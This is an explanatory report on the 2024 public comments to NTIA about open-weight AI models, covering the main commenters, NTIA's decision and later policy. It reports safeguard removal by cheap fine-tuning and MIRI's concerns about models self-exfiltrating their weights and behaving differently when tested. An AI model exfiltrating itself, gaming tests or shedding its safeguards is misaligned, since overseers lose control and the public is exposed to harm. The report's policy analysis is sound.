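# Comments to NTIA on open-weight AI models, 2024: researchers, civil society and AI safety groups

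## What NTIA asked in 2024, who answered and what it decided

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public whether developers of powerful AI models should be free to publish the models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download. NTIA is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It received more than 300 comments from AI companies, university researchers, civil-liberties groups, biosecurity experts, investors and organisations that fear an AI catastrophe. In July 2024 NTIA did not recommend restricting such releases at that time, but it wanted the government to develop the ability to tell if restrictions became necessary.

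### What weights are and what follows from releasing them

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running a huge number of examples through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. The trained weights are stored in a file, and someone who has that file and some fairly standard code can run the model, even without the training data or any idea of how the developer prepared it.

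A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Such a model is closed, as the models behind ChatGPT were. A developer can also post the weights online, as Meta and the French company Mistral had done, which makes the model open-weight. "Open source" is a more contested label, because a developer may publish the weights but keep the training data and code private.

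NTIA's July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), starts with what changes once a model's weights are public. One change is that anyone can alter the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little further on new data. This costs a small fraction of what it costs to build a model. Developers in Thailand have used fine-tuning to get a model that works well in Thai. A malicious user can also use it to train away a model's refusals and then share the altered version.

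People can also run the model on their own machines. A hospital or a bank can then use it without sending confidential records to an AI company, which is a large part of the appeal. But the privacy covers everyone. The company behind a closed model can look at what users ask, what the model answers and how customers fine-tune it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, pointed out in its comment that nobody can do this for a model running on a stranger's computer. MIRI (2024) also stressed that release is irreversible, and NTIA agreed. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, but that does nothing about the copies people already have. Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator, so in that case there was not even a host to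 ask. (NTIA did see a little more grip on the largest models, since people tend to run those in commercial data centres.)

### From the executive order to the request for comment

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, President Biden's broad order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.6 he told the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public, through NTIA, on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and to report back with recommendations within 270 days.

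Biden's order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, the weights). The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards against such uses.

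NTIA conceded that the size requirement left many capable open-weight models outside its remit because they had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that smaller models kept catching up with bigger ones. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gave the example of Evo, a 7-billion-parameter model that designs DNA, RNA and proteins. The centre's biosecurity researchers wanted NTIA to consider models of this kind even though Evo was too small for the order to cover.

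NTIA announced its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 21 February 2024, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it on 26 February. Commenters had 30 days, until 27 March, to answer nine groups of questions, one of them with ten parts. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that 30 days was too short. The Chamber had already joined other business associations in asking for an extension.

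NTIA first asked what "open" or "widely available" should mean. It asked whether the definition should depend on how widely a model had been distributed, and suggested 10,000 or a million recipients as possible thresholds. It also asked about forms of access between a web page and a free download. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, had by then come to see openness as a gradient. A developer might, for instance, give weights only to vetted researchers or release a model in stages.

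NTIA also asked how the risks of public weights compare with those of private weights and of other software and information sources. This comparison is about marginal risk, the danger that release adds to what people can already do with a closed model or a search engine. In *National Security and Open Weight Models*, a speech given six days before the deadline, Davidson (2024) listed the importance of marginal risk among the things the agency had already learned.

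In a third question, NTIA asked whether anyone could estimate the lag between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it, and what would make that lag grow or shrink. The lag matters because, if it is two years, the government has two years to observe a dangerous ability in a model that its developer can still monitor and switch off. NTIA also asked whether anyone could regain control of weights already in circulation, and whether the amount of computation used in training (the order's cutoff was 10^26 operations) would remain a useful measure of risk.

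### Who answered

NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, puts the number at 362 in *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Neither organization explains the difference. Late or duplicate filings could account for it, but that is a guess. NTIA was still using 332 in July.

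The Initiative's round-up is a useful guide to one side of the debate, but it can't be used to measure opinion, because the Initiative campaigns for open source and chose the responses it found compelling. It summarises 31 comments. Most of the commenters, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the Wikimedia Foundation, praise openness or warn against restricting it. The software company Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". The round-up leaves out MIRI, the Johns Hopkins centre and the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that asked the government, in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

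The most detailed argument on the other side came from researchers at Stanford and Princeton, whose joint comment Stanford HAI (2024) published. Its 21 signatories wrote in a personal capacity. They include Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab that filed its own comment, and Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, so a count of the pro-openness submissions somewhat overstates their independence from one another. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, drafted a joint letter that other organisations signed, and CDT (2024) also filed its own comments.

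The table describes these commenters and what they stood to gain or lose. Its entries for EleutherAI and Andreessen Horowitz are based on the Open Source Initiative's summaries.

| Commenter | Type of organisation | Interest in the outcome | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Princeton researchers (Stanford HAI) | Academics | Use open weights in their research | Show added risk before restricting |
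| EleutherAI | Nonprofit AI lab | Trains and releases open models | Do not restrict: high cost, little benefit |
| Mozilla | Nonprofit behind the Firefox browser | Makes open-source software | Protect openness (joint letter with CDT) |
| CDT | Digital-rights nonprofit | Technology companies are among its donors | Protect openness (joint letter with Mozilla) |
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Venture capital firm | Owns stakes in AI start-ups, Mistral among them | Distrust general claims that open models are riskier |
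| MIRI | Nonprofit research institute | Exists to reduce the risk from smarter-than-human AI | Release only if confident of no significant harm |
| Center for AI Policy | Advocacy group | Lobbies for binding AI safety rules | Forecast better; withhold high-risk weights |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | University research centre | Works to prevent pandemics and biological attacks | Plan for future abilities; consider narrow export controls |

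The Center for AI Safety, which is separate from the similarly named Center for AI Policy, also commented. It is a research nonprofit in San Francisco, best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University that focuses on national security, commented as well.

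Andreessen Horowitz had the most direct financial interest of any commenter in the table. It also suspected its opponents of self-interest, warning NTIA about AI companies that play up the risks of open models to shield themselves from competition. Such suspicions seem fair for both me-too competitors and incumbents, but a commenter's financial motives don't determine whether the risks are real.

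### What NTIA decided

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. It concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with biological or other mass-casualty weapons than they could get from the internet, and it called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. It weighed these uncertain risks against benefits it considered real, such as letting smaller organisations take part in AI research and reducing the market power of a few large developers.

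So NTIA recommended an ongoing process instead of a rule. The government should collect evidence by encouraging (and, if appropriate, compelling) audits and disclosures, funding research, and keeping a list of risks with indicators and thresholds for each. It should evaluate that evidence, including by measuring how far open models lag behind closed ones. It should also be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access to the weights of particular models.

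NTIA acknowledged a difficulty in this plan. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release may turn up only after its release, when nobody can take it back. NTIA's solution was to use the leading closed models as an early warning, because open-weight models would probably match them "within months or years". The plan therefore depends on the lag being long enough for officials to see a dangerous ability in a closed model, agree that it is dangerous and act, and a lag of only months would leave them little time.

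### What became of the advice

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended NTIA's mandate. In July 2025 his administration published an AI Action Plan that firmly favoured open models. The White House let developers decide whether to release weights, promised them a supportive environment, and told NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

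Part of the proposed monitoring now exists, though not under NTIA. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of another Commerce Department agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests prominent open-weight models and estimates how far they trail closed ones, which is close to the lag measurement NTIA had asked for. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated another Chinese model, released on 16 June, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older, and similar in cyber abilities to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported joint testing with the British government's AI Security Institute.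 The tests included ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3, also Chinese and open-weight, scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2.

There is less evidence that the government carried out the rest of NTIA's scheme. No agency appears to have published thresholds at which the government would try to restrict a model's weights. CAISI ran these tests on models from Chinese companies, and an American rule on publishing weights would not have stopped those companies from releasing them.

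China has also changed the political question. In 2024 the Stanford and Princeton researchers could describe the United States as a global leader in open models. By September 2026 members of Congress were advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the findings of a seven-month investigation into American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. They had taken evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

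In their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. They also found that the United States had no open-weight competitor at the same price and performance. They compared this to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They expected models to be harder to trace than hardware, since anyone can rename a model and build it into another product. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counted 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a bill of materials listing the AI models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

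The chairmen wrote their report to make a case against Chinese models, but one of their arguments would also apply to the American open-weight models they want to see built. They wrote that people can strip the safeguards from the newest model from Zhipu (the company behind GLM-5.2) for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, because its weights are public.

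## The case for leaving weights open unless added risk is shown

In the joint comment that Stanford HAI published, researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued that anyone who wants special rules for open models must first show marginal risk. They said nobody had done so for most kinds of misuse.

### Six steps for showing added risk

The comment condenses a longer paper, and 16 of its 21 signatories are among the paper's authors. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method that computer-security specialists use to analyse threats. They wanted any study of misuse to take six steps:

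1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government would go about it differently.
2. Describe how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Show what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition, including by using AI.
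6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The comment to NTIA has five steps because it merges the paper's second and third. The paper also gives more detail on the baseline, which can be either the world as it is or a release of the same model behind a programming interface. Researchers who compare an open release with the interface must check how well the closed model's safeguards work, because people get around those too.

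Biological weapons are an example of why the steps matter. A language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the internet, and a lack of information may not be what stops most attackers. Kapoor and colleagues thought the research on open models had been so contentious partly because different researchers had completed different steps.

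### What the existing studies left out

The paper's authors picked one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which steps it had taken.

| Kind of misuse | Main gap in the study |
|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient) | Does not analyse whether the emails would get past existing filters |
| Cyberattacks | Gives no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident |
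| Disinformation | Counts the cost of writing posts but not of spreading them |
| Biological weapons | Makes no comparison with information already on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Makes little direct comparison with closed models |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) | Does not describe existing defences |
| Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | None: the study took every step and showed added risk |

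The comment to NTIA reports this as six areas out of seven without persuasive evidence, but that result is weaker than it sounds. The sample is one study per area, and the one on voice cloning dates from 2019, before Llama or Stable Diffusion existed. Studies could also be in the sample without comparing open models with anything, so some may not have been meant to show added risk. Kapoor and colleagues say that a gap doesn't make a study wrong. Their review is decent evidence that the added risk was mostly unproven in early 2024, but it isn't evidence that the risk was low.

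Much therefore depends on what the government should do while the added risk is unknown. The Stanford and Princeton researchers wanted it to fund research, consider requiring disclosures, and hold off on substantive requirements for developers until there was substantial evidence. CDT supported this default on the grounds that governments have traditionally needed a specific risk before intervening aggressively, and that this protects civil liberties and science from arbitrary limits.

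The researchers also worried that rules that look neutral could discourage open release. If the law made developers liable for whatever people do with their models, open developers might stop publishing weights, because they have no control over users.

### Two assessments with opposite answers

The researchers did two preliminary assessments of their own. One covered automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers already had good tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it breaks. Defenders use the same tools, pay outsiders to report bugs, and layer their protections so that one flaw isn't enough to compromise a system.

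Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk of attackers finding software flaws. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 code with a recently disclosed flaw, both spotted it. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, but it would struggle to tell an attacker from a security engineer because looking for bugs is ordinary work. Defenders can also get more out of the same model because they have better access to their own systems.

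They acknowledged that this assumes defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models won't drastically change the balance between attack and defence. I would not rely much on that last assumption.

 Two chatbots from 2023 finding the same bug in one snippet of code is thin evidence about models that can write a working attack.

In the other assessment, on digitally altered NCII (fake sexual images of real people), the authors found that open image models added considerable risk. This harm is also older than open models. People have long used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with cruder technology. But a user can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person and share the result, which lets people with no skill make images of that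 person. Developers of closed models can block such requests, while users of open models easily get around the blocks. Several real cases had already done clear harm, and the available defences looked weak.

Older tools existed in both cases, so the answers differ mostly because of the fourth and fifth steps. There were known victims of NCII but no known attacks for vulnerability detection. A company can also use a bug-finding model to protect itself, but having the image model doesn't protect a woman whose classmates use it to make fake nudes of her.

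### Why they preferred downstream measures

Even for NCII and CSAM, the Stanford and Princeton researchers thought it might be best to intervene downstream, after a model's release. Many image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Authorities and platforms can still target versions tailored for making NCII, and the images themselves. Downstream measures also work whatever the source of the harm. For example, an email filter can catch a scam whether a person, a closed model or an open model wrote it.

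Downstream measures have limits. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI-generated CSAM may overwhelm the police and that people can share NCII through anonymous or encrypted channels. NTIA acknowledged that the evidence on NCII was good because the models were already out. Policymakers who wait for such evidence will tend to recommend downstream measures, because few other options remain once a model has been released.

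The authors concede that their framework can't determine whether a model should be released. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. They also leave out AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative, and that omission matters a great deal to a group like MIRI.

### What other supporters added

Many commenters took up the idea of marginal risk. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, wanted the government to replace vague discussion of risk with precise study. They also valued open models because they let many people learn how the technology works and adapt it to needs that companies ignore.

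EleutherAI drew on its experience of releasing models. In passages that NTIA quotes, it said that open weights let researchers outside a few industry labs work on safety, and also help those labs. It cited a study of how language models memorise their training data. The study team, which included Google researchers, had written that the work would have been impossible without EleutherAI's public dataset and models. EleutherAI was less confident about the future of open models, because their main obstacle is funding, which a handful of rich backers can withdraw.

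Mozilla's most distinctive argument was that open weights make it easier for companies to change suppliers. A company that builds its product around one closed model's interface may have to rebuild the product to switch. With open weights, it can keep the model and move to another host.

CDT questioned how much safer closed models were. It cited an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on fewer than 100 harmful examples and largely undid the safeguards of both. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made GPT-3.5 Turbo give more harmful answers. CDT also pointed out that fake sexual images of Taylor Swift and a robocall imitating President Biden's voice both came from closed tools. But it conceded that the companies could respond afterwards. Microsoft changed its filters and the voice company ElevenLabs blocked the user, neither of which the publisher of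 an open model can do.

On 25 March 2024, two days before the deadline, civil-society groups and academics sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo the joint letter drafted by Mozilla and CDT. They argued that many of AI's most promising uses had already grown out of open source and open science (letter posted by the Open Source Initiative, 2024). According to CDT's summary, they feared that broad rules based on speculative risks would sacrifice these benefits, leave safety problems neglected and undermine democratic values.

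Andreessen Horowitz warned about AI companies that play up risk to limit competition. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) reported a similar remark by the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz, who called parts of Biden's executive order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. That motive could explain why a closed developer might exaggerate risk, but it doesn't explain the concerns of MIRI or the Johns Hopkins centre, which have no models to sell.

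Andreessen Horowitz disclosed in a later submission to the government, *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), that it was a leading investor in open-source AI developers. It was still campaigning for open weights in August 2026, when it signed an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published.

A few commenters made a legal argument based on the First Amendment. Writing for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) compared weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*. They claimed that people who publish weights have a protected free-speech interest. Mozilla suggested in a footnote that court rulings protecting source code might extend to weights, and CDT devoted several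 pages to the First Amendment. If judges agreed, the government would have to justify restrictions in court. But the law was far from settled, and NTIA also cited the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who denied that there is any general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

### How independent the supporters were

These groups overlap beyond their signatures on the Stanford and Princeton comment. Staff of CDT, EleutherAI, the Open Source Initiative, GitHub, Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla's AI company co-wrote Kapoor and colleagues' paper, although in a personal capacity. CDT's comment relies on that paper for its account of marginal risk. One co-author, Kevin Bankston of CDT, was also a contact for the joint letter, according to the copy in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter*. When several of these organisations recommend the same test, they are partly repeating one group's work.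 However, the Johns Hopkins centre, which was on the other side, also cited the paper and agreed that marginal risk matters.

NTIA's endnotes probably misattribute a paragraph to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a mixed group of experts. The paragraph appears word for word in the Stanford and Princeton comment, which makes it look as if one comment copied the other, but it isn't on the page NTIA cites from the group's comment.

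The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) took a more cautious line. It favoured openness but also asked for "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests that match the risk of a release.

### What "open" should mean

The working group also thought that the debate paid too much attention to weights, since what a developer releases, to whom and in what stages can matter as much. Hugging Face (2024) similarly argued that "open" and "widely available" are separate ideas, and that a definition of "open" should consider all the components that shape a model's effects.

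Kapoor and colleagues used a simpler definition, counting a model as open if its weights were widely available, even if the developer kept the data private or the licence banned some uses. That definition suits an analysis of misuse, because a criminal can ignore the licence and doesn't need the data. It is less suited to analysing benefits, because several of them depend on what else the developer publishes.

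### How well the claimed benefits hold up

Good examples support the claim that open weights benefit safety research. CDT describes a study of language models in which GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for defendants whose statements were in African American English. The researchers couldn't run all their tests on GPT-4 because its interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely next words or word fragments. With open weights, auditors can look inside the model and trace which parts of an input led to an answer.

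RAND, a policy research organisation, told NTIA that developers could provide many of the benefits of open weights at less risk by giving people controlled access. But the developer would then decide who gets access. CDT cites an open letter in which more than 300 researchers complained that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms to deter some tests.

Weights alone also don't allow every kind of research. The Stanford and Princeton researchers concede that finding out how a model picked up a bias requires the training data as well. In one of CDT's own examples, researchers found CSAM in LAION, a collection of images that developers use to train both open and closed models. They could do this because the dataset was public, and published weights would not have been enough.

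On transparency, the comment cites the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which open developers did better than closed ones on nine of 13 dimensions. This correlation doesn't show that releasing weights makes developers more transparent, since a company inclined to publish may release both its weights and its documentation. The weights alone give no information about a developer's data sources, labour practices or energy use.

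Open weights also let people keep their data private by running a model themselves. CDT notes that this no longer takes special hardware, since Mistral 7B can run on a laptop or even a phone. Someone who uses an open model through a cloud company still sends their data to that company.

Supporters had the most doubts about the benefits to competition. Open weights clearly save money. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices, and CDT lists chatbots that researchers built by fine-tuning the original Llama for $100 to $600. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024), filed by a consumer advocacy group, added that open technology can stop dominant companies from shutting out new rivals. But Kapoor and colleagues admit that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. They also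 don't expect open models to reduce the concentration in chips and computing, which every developer needs. Open models don't guarantee variety either, since most developers who build on them choose from the same few.

Large companies can also use openness to strengthen their own position. CDT gives the example of Google, which gained power from its open-source Android system even as Android gave phone makers an alternative to Apple. In a passage that NTIA quotes, the ACLU (2024) and its co-signers warned that a large developer may benefit from other people's work on its open platform and later withdraw its commitment to openness, knowing that smaller firms can't afford to compete alone. Those firms could keep using the models already released but would have no right to later ones.

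## The case for testing first and withholding the most dangerous weights

Small firms and criminals alike can keep using an open model after its developer gives up on openness or regrets the release. Several commenters therefore wanted to reverse the burden of proof that the Stanford and Princeton researchers had proposed, at least for the most powerful models. These models would be tested for dangerous abilities before their weights went online, and the developer would keep the weights private if the danger was too great.

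Their comments contain versions of one argument:

1. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the developer's safeguards, and can often add abilities that the developer left out.
3. Nobody can reliably predict what future models will be able to do, or discover everything that a finished model can do.
4. So developers should rule out dangerous abilities before they publish the weights.

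MIRI used every step of the argument. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers 2024), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence research group in Washington, relied mostly on the permanence of release and the ease of removing safeguards. The Johns Hopkins centre was more concerned that outsiders can add abilities to an open model and that these abilities were improving quickly. The Center for AI Policy asked for better forecasting, which assumes that current forecasts are poor.

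NTIA accepted all three premises and still recommended no restrictions. That is consistent because the argument also assumes that the possible harm is bad enough to justify losing the benefits of release in the meantime. Nobody can recall published encryption software either, and criminals use it. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology-policy think tank, cited encryption as a past debate that should teach policymakers not to restrict open models. Anyone who wants to treat AI differently has to explain why it could cause much worse harm.

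### MIRI's standard for release

In its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began by conceding that the AI systems of the time probably could not cause a catastrophe, mainly because they weren't capable enough. It also counted the value of outside safety research as a reason to make those models more open. But it wanted to set a precedent for later systems, under which developers would release weights only if they could be confident that doing so would not cause significant harm.

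MIRI thought that models might already help attackers more than a search engine does, because models can tailor an explanation to the reader and combine information from many sources. It gave no measurements to support this, so the claim would not have satisfied the Stanford and Princeton researchers.

MIRI's bigger worry was that future models would escape human control. One route is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a computer where its developer can't monitor it. A large AI company might eventually learn to prevent this, but if the weights are public, everyone who runs the model has to take the same precautions, including people who are careless or have little money for security.

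NTIA dealt with loss of control in an endnote. It called the risk speculative, since the AI agents of 2024 couldn't do complex or open-ended tasks on their own. But it agreed that open models raise particular concerns here, because users can give them more permissions than the developer intended.

MIRI doubted that testing could settle whether a model was safe. Before training, developers are largely guessing what a model will be able to do, and MIRI quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling such predictions a "fun guessing game". After training, people keep finding better prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods that make the same model more capable. Publishing the weights lets many more people try, so a model that passed its tests may later turn out to be dangerous. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. MIRI pointed to an early example in Anthropic's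 Claude 3 Opus.

It nevertheless described a test that could clear a model of concerns about misuse. Evaluators, some from outside the company, would try every feasible technique to get help with dangerous tasks. If they got no meaningful help, and had good reason to think they had brought out the model's full abilities, the developer could consider the weights safe to release.

MIRI had no equivalent test for harm that a model causes by itself. It hoped researchers might one day understand models well enough to show that a particular model lacks the mechanisms for, say, finding security flaws. Even that would not be enough for an open model, because someone could fine-tune it to add the ability.

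MIRI wrote that nobody could yet be confident that a model lacked a given ability. Taken literally, that would have ruled out nearly every release in 2024, yet MIRI was fairly relaxed about that year's models. Its confidence in them came from a general judgement that they were weak, and it didn't specify how capable a model would have to be before such a judgement was no longer enough.

MIRI also examined two company safety policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which both tie the required precautions to a model's abilities. MIRI inferred that a company following them could not publish the weights of a sufficiently powerful model, because the precautions would not carry over to downloaded copies. But it thought both policies involved a lot of guesswork. It wanted developers to show that their tests bring out a model's full abilities, that the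 practice tasks measure the dangerous ability, and that the developers haven't overlooked other ways the model could do serious harm.

Keeping weights private isn't a complete solution, because they can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. MIRI expected leaks to become more likely as companies put models on phones and other consumer devices, where more people can access the weights.

### The regulation MIRI wanted

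MIRI wanted the government to stop releases that were not in the public interest and wanted regulators to monitor and audit AI developers, because competition might lead companies to neglect safety. It argued on moral grounds that developers should not be allowed to impose extreme risks on people who never agreed to them. It didn't set out a licensing system or name an agency to run one.

MIRI considered Biden's cutoff of 10^26 training operations adequate at the time for deciding which developers should share safety information. But it cited an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the computing, or about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, well below the cutoff.

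MIRI therefore wanted a regulator with the power to change thresholds quickly and set them based on where the technology was heading. It would have preferred to measure dangerous abilities directly, but nobody had a principled way to do so. Even a frequently updated threshold could fail after a sudden breakthrough in efficiency.

### Forecasts, thresholds and staged release

The Center for AI Policy recommended withholding high-risk weights and improving methods for forecasting when highly capable AI might arrive. The government would need good forecasts to identify high-risk models before their weights are released.

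NTIA gave an illustrative example of how the government could turn a finding about a model's abilities into a decision. Officials would ask how much expertise someone needs to make a weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If a person with a relevant master's degree could do it with materials sold without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government might do nothing. The example is useful because it shows that restricting the weights is only one option, even when the danger is real.

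NTIA also listed licensing as a possible measure. The government could require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, or have an agency review the terms on which they planned to share it. NTIA warned that restrictions on access would place substantial burdens on open developers, and said they should require significant evidence of risk.

Anthony Barrett, a researcher on AI risk management, proposed a staged release in a passage that NTIA quotes. A developer would first offer the model under controlled access and publish the weights only if no substantial risks or harms emerged over a sufficient period. This would probably catch problems that ordinary users run into, but it would be worse at revealing what people could do by retraining the model, unless some early users were allowed to retrain it. It would also take time. NTIA cites an estimate that serious research on a model's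 social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

It is hard to tell where two well-known AI safety organisations stood in this debate. NTIA's endnotes quote dozens of commenters but not the Center for AI Safety. They quote one sentence from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The institute told NTIA that supposedly open systems "lie across a spectrum of access", with different benefits and risks. Google and several industry groups made much the same point, so the quotation doesn't show whether the institute wanted restrictions.

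### Biological models and abilities that outsiders can add

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NTIA to concentrate on the risk that someone uses AI to start a pandemic. Its main example was Evo, the DNA-designing model that fell below Biden's size threshold. The center expected such models to grow quickly.

As a precaution, Evo's developers left out of its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The Johns Hopkins centre knew of no technical obstacle to an outsider with suitable data adding this training at a fraction of the original cost. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a group of viruses that infect humans. The centre concluded that a developer's decision to leave out dangerous abilities is "far from final" once the weights are public.

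A model trained to refuse a question may still contain the answer, and fine-tuning can make the model give it. The centre cited researchers at MIT who removed safeguards from the largest Llama 2 model for about $200 in computing. Evo's developers had taken the stronger precaution of trying to keep the knowledge out of the model in the first place, but public weights undermined that too.

The example was ordinary biotechnology involving adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to deliver treatments. It shows that outsiders can retrain a model on material its developers had excluded, but not whether the result would give real help to someone planning an attack. The centre acknowledged that nobody had published an evaluation of how much models like Evo would add.

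The Johns Hopkins centre acknowledged that in several small studies, people using language models were not significantly better at planning a biological attack than people with only a search engine. A good plan is also still far from a weapon. But the centre thought these results offered little reassurance about the future. In OpenAI's study, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures, though none of the differences was statistically significant. I think this is weak evidence, because the five measures came from the same people doing the same tasks, so they were not independent.

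Gaps in the research gave the centre better reasons for caution. No study had measured the effect of a language model trained specifically on relevant biology, or of language models and biological design models used together. Laboratory automation was also reducing the practical skill that biological work requires. If skill becomes less of an obstacle, information matters more, and a study from 2023 may underestimate how much a later model helps.

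The centre recommended that the government develop tests for whether a model makes it substantially easier to bring back dangerous viruses or create new ones that could start a pandemic. It also recommended that the government consider mandatory limits where the risks of open access exceed the benefits. Vaccine developers might still need a dangerous model, but the centre did not think their need justified giving everyone access.

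For enforcement, the Johns Hopkins centre suggested export controls, which can cover technical information as well as goods. In rare and controversial cases, the US government has used them to stop people from publishing software. The centre wanted officials to prepare narrow controls on models for use if the danger became real, but not to impose them in 2024. It acknowledged that earlier attempts to control open software were a cautionary tale.

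### Abuse that was already happening

In a passage that NTIA quotes, Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology to protect children from sexual abuse, reported that offenders were already using open models to make sexual images of children from innocent photographs, which helped them extort more victims. Children were also using such images to bully other children. The two sides agreed about the facts of this harm, since child sexual abuse material was the one area where the researchers whose comment Stanford HAI published had found a complete demonstration of added risk.

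Thorn's evidence supports the premise that release is permanent, since the harm continued after it was widely known. But it gives little support to a rule aimed at the most powerful future models. One of the models involved, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has only 860 million parameters, according to NTIA, and people already have copies. To prevent this kind of abuse, developers would have had to test small image models before release, including for what they could do after users fine-tuned them. The passage from Thorn describes the harm but doesn't propose a remedy.

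### What the security researchers recommended

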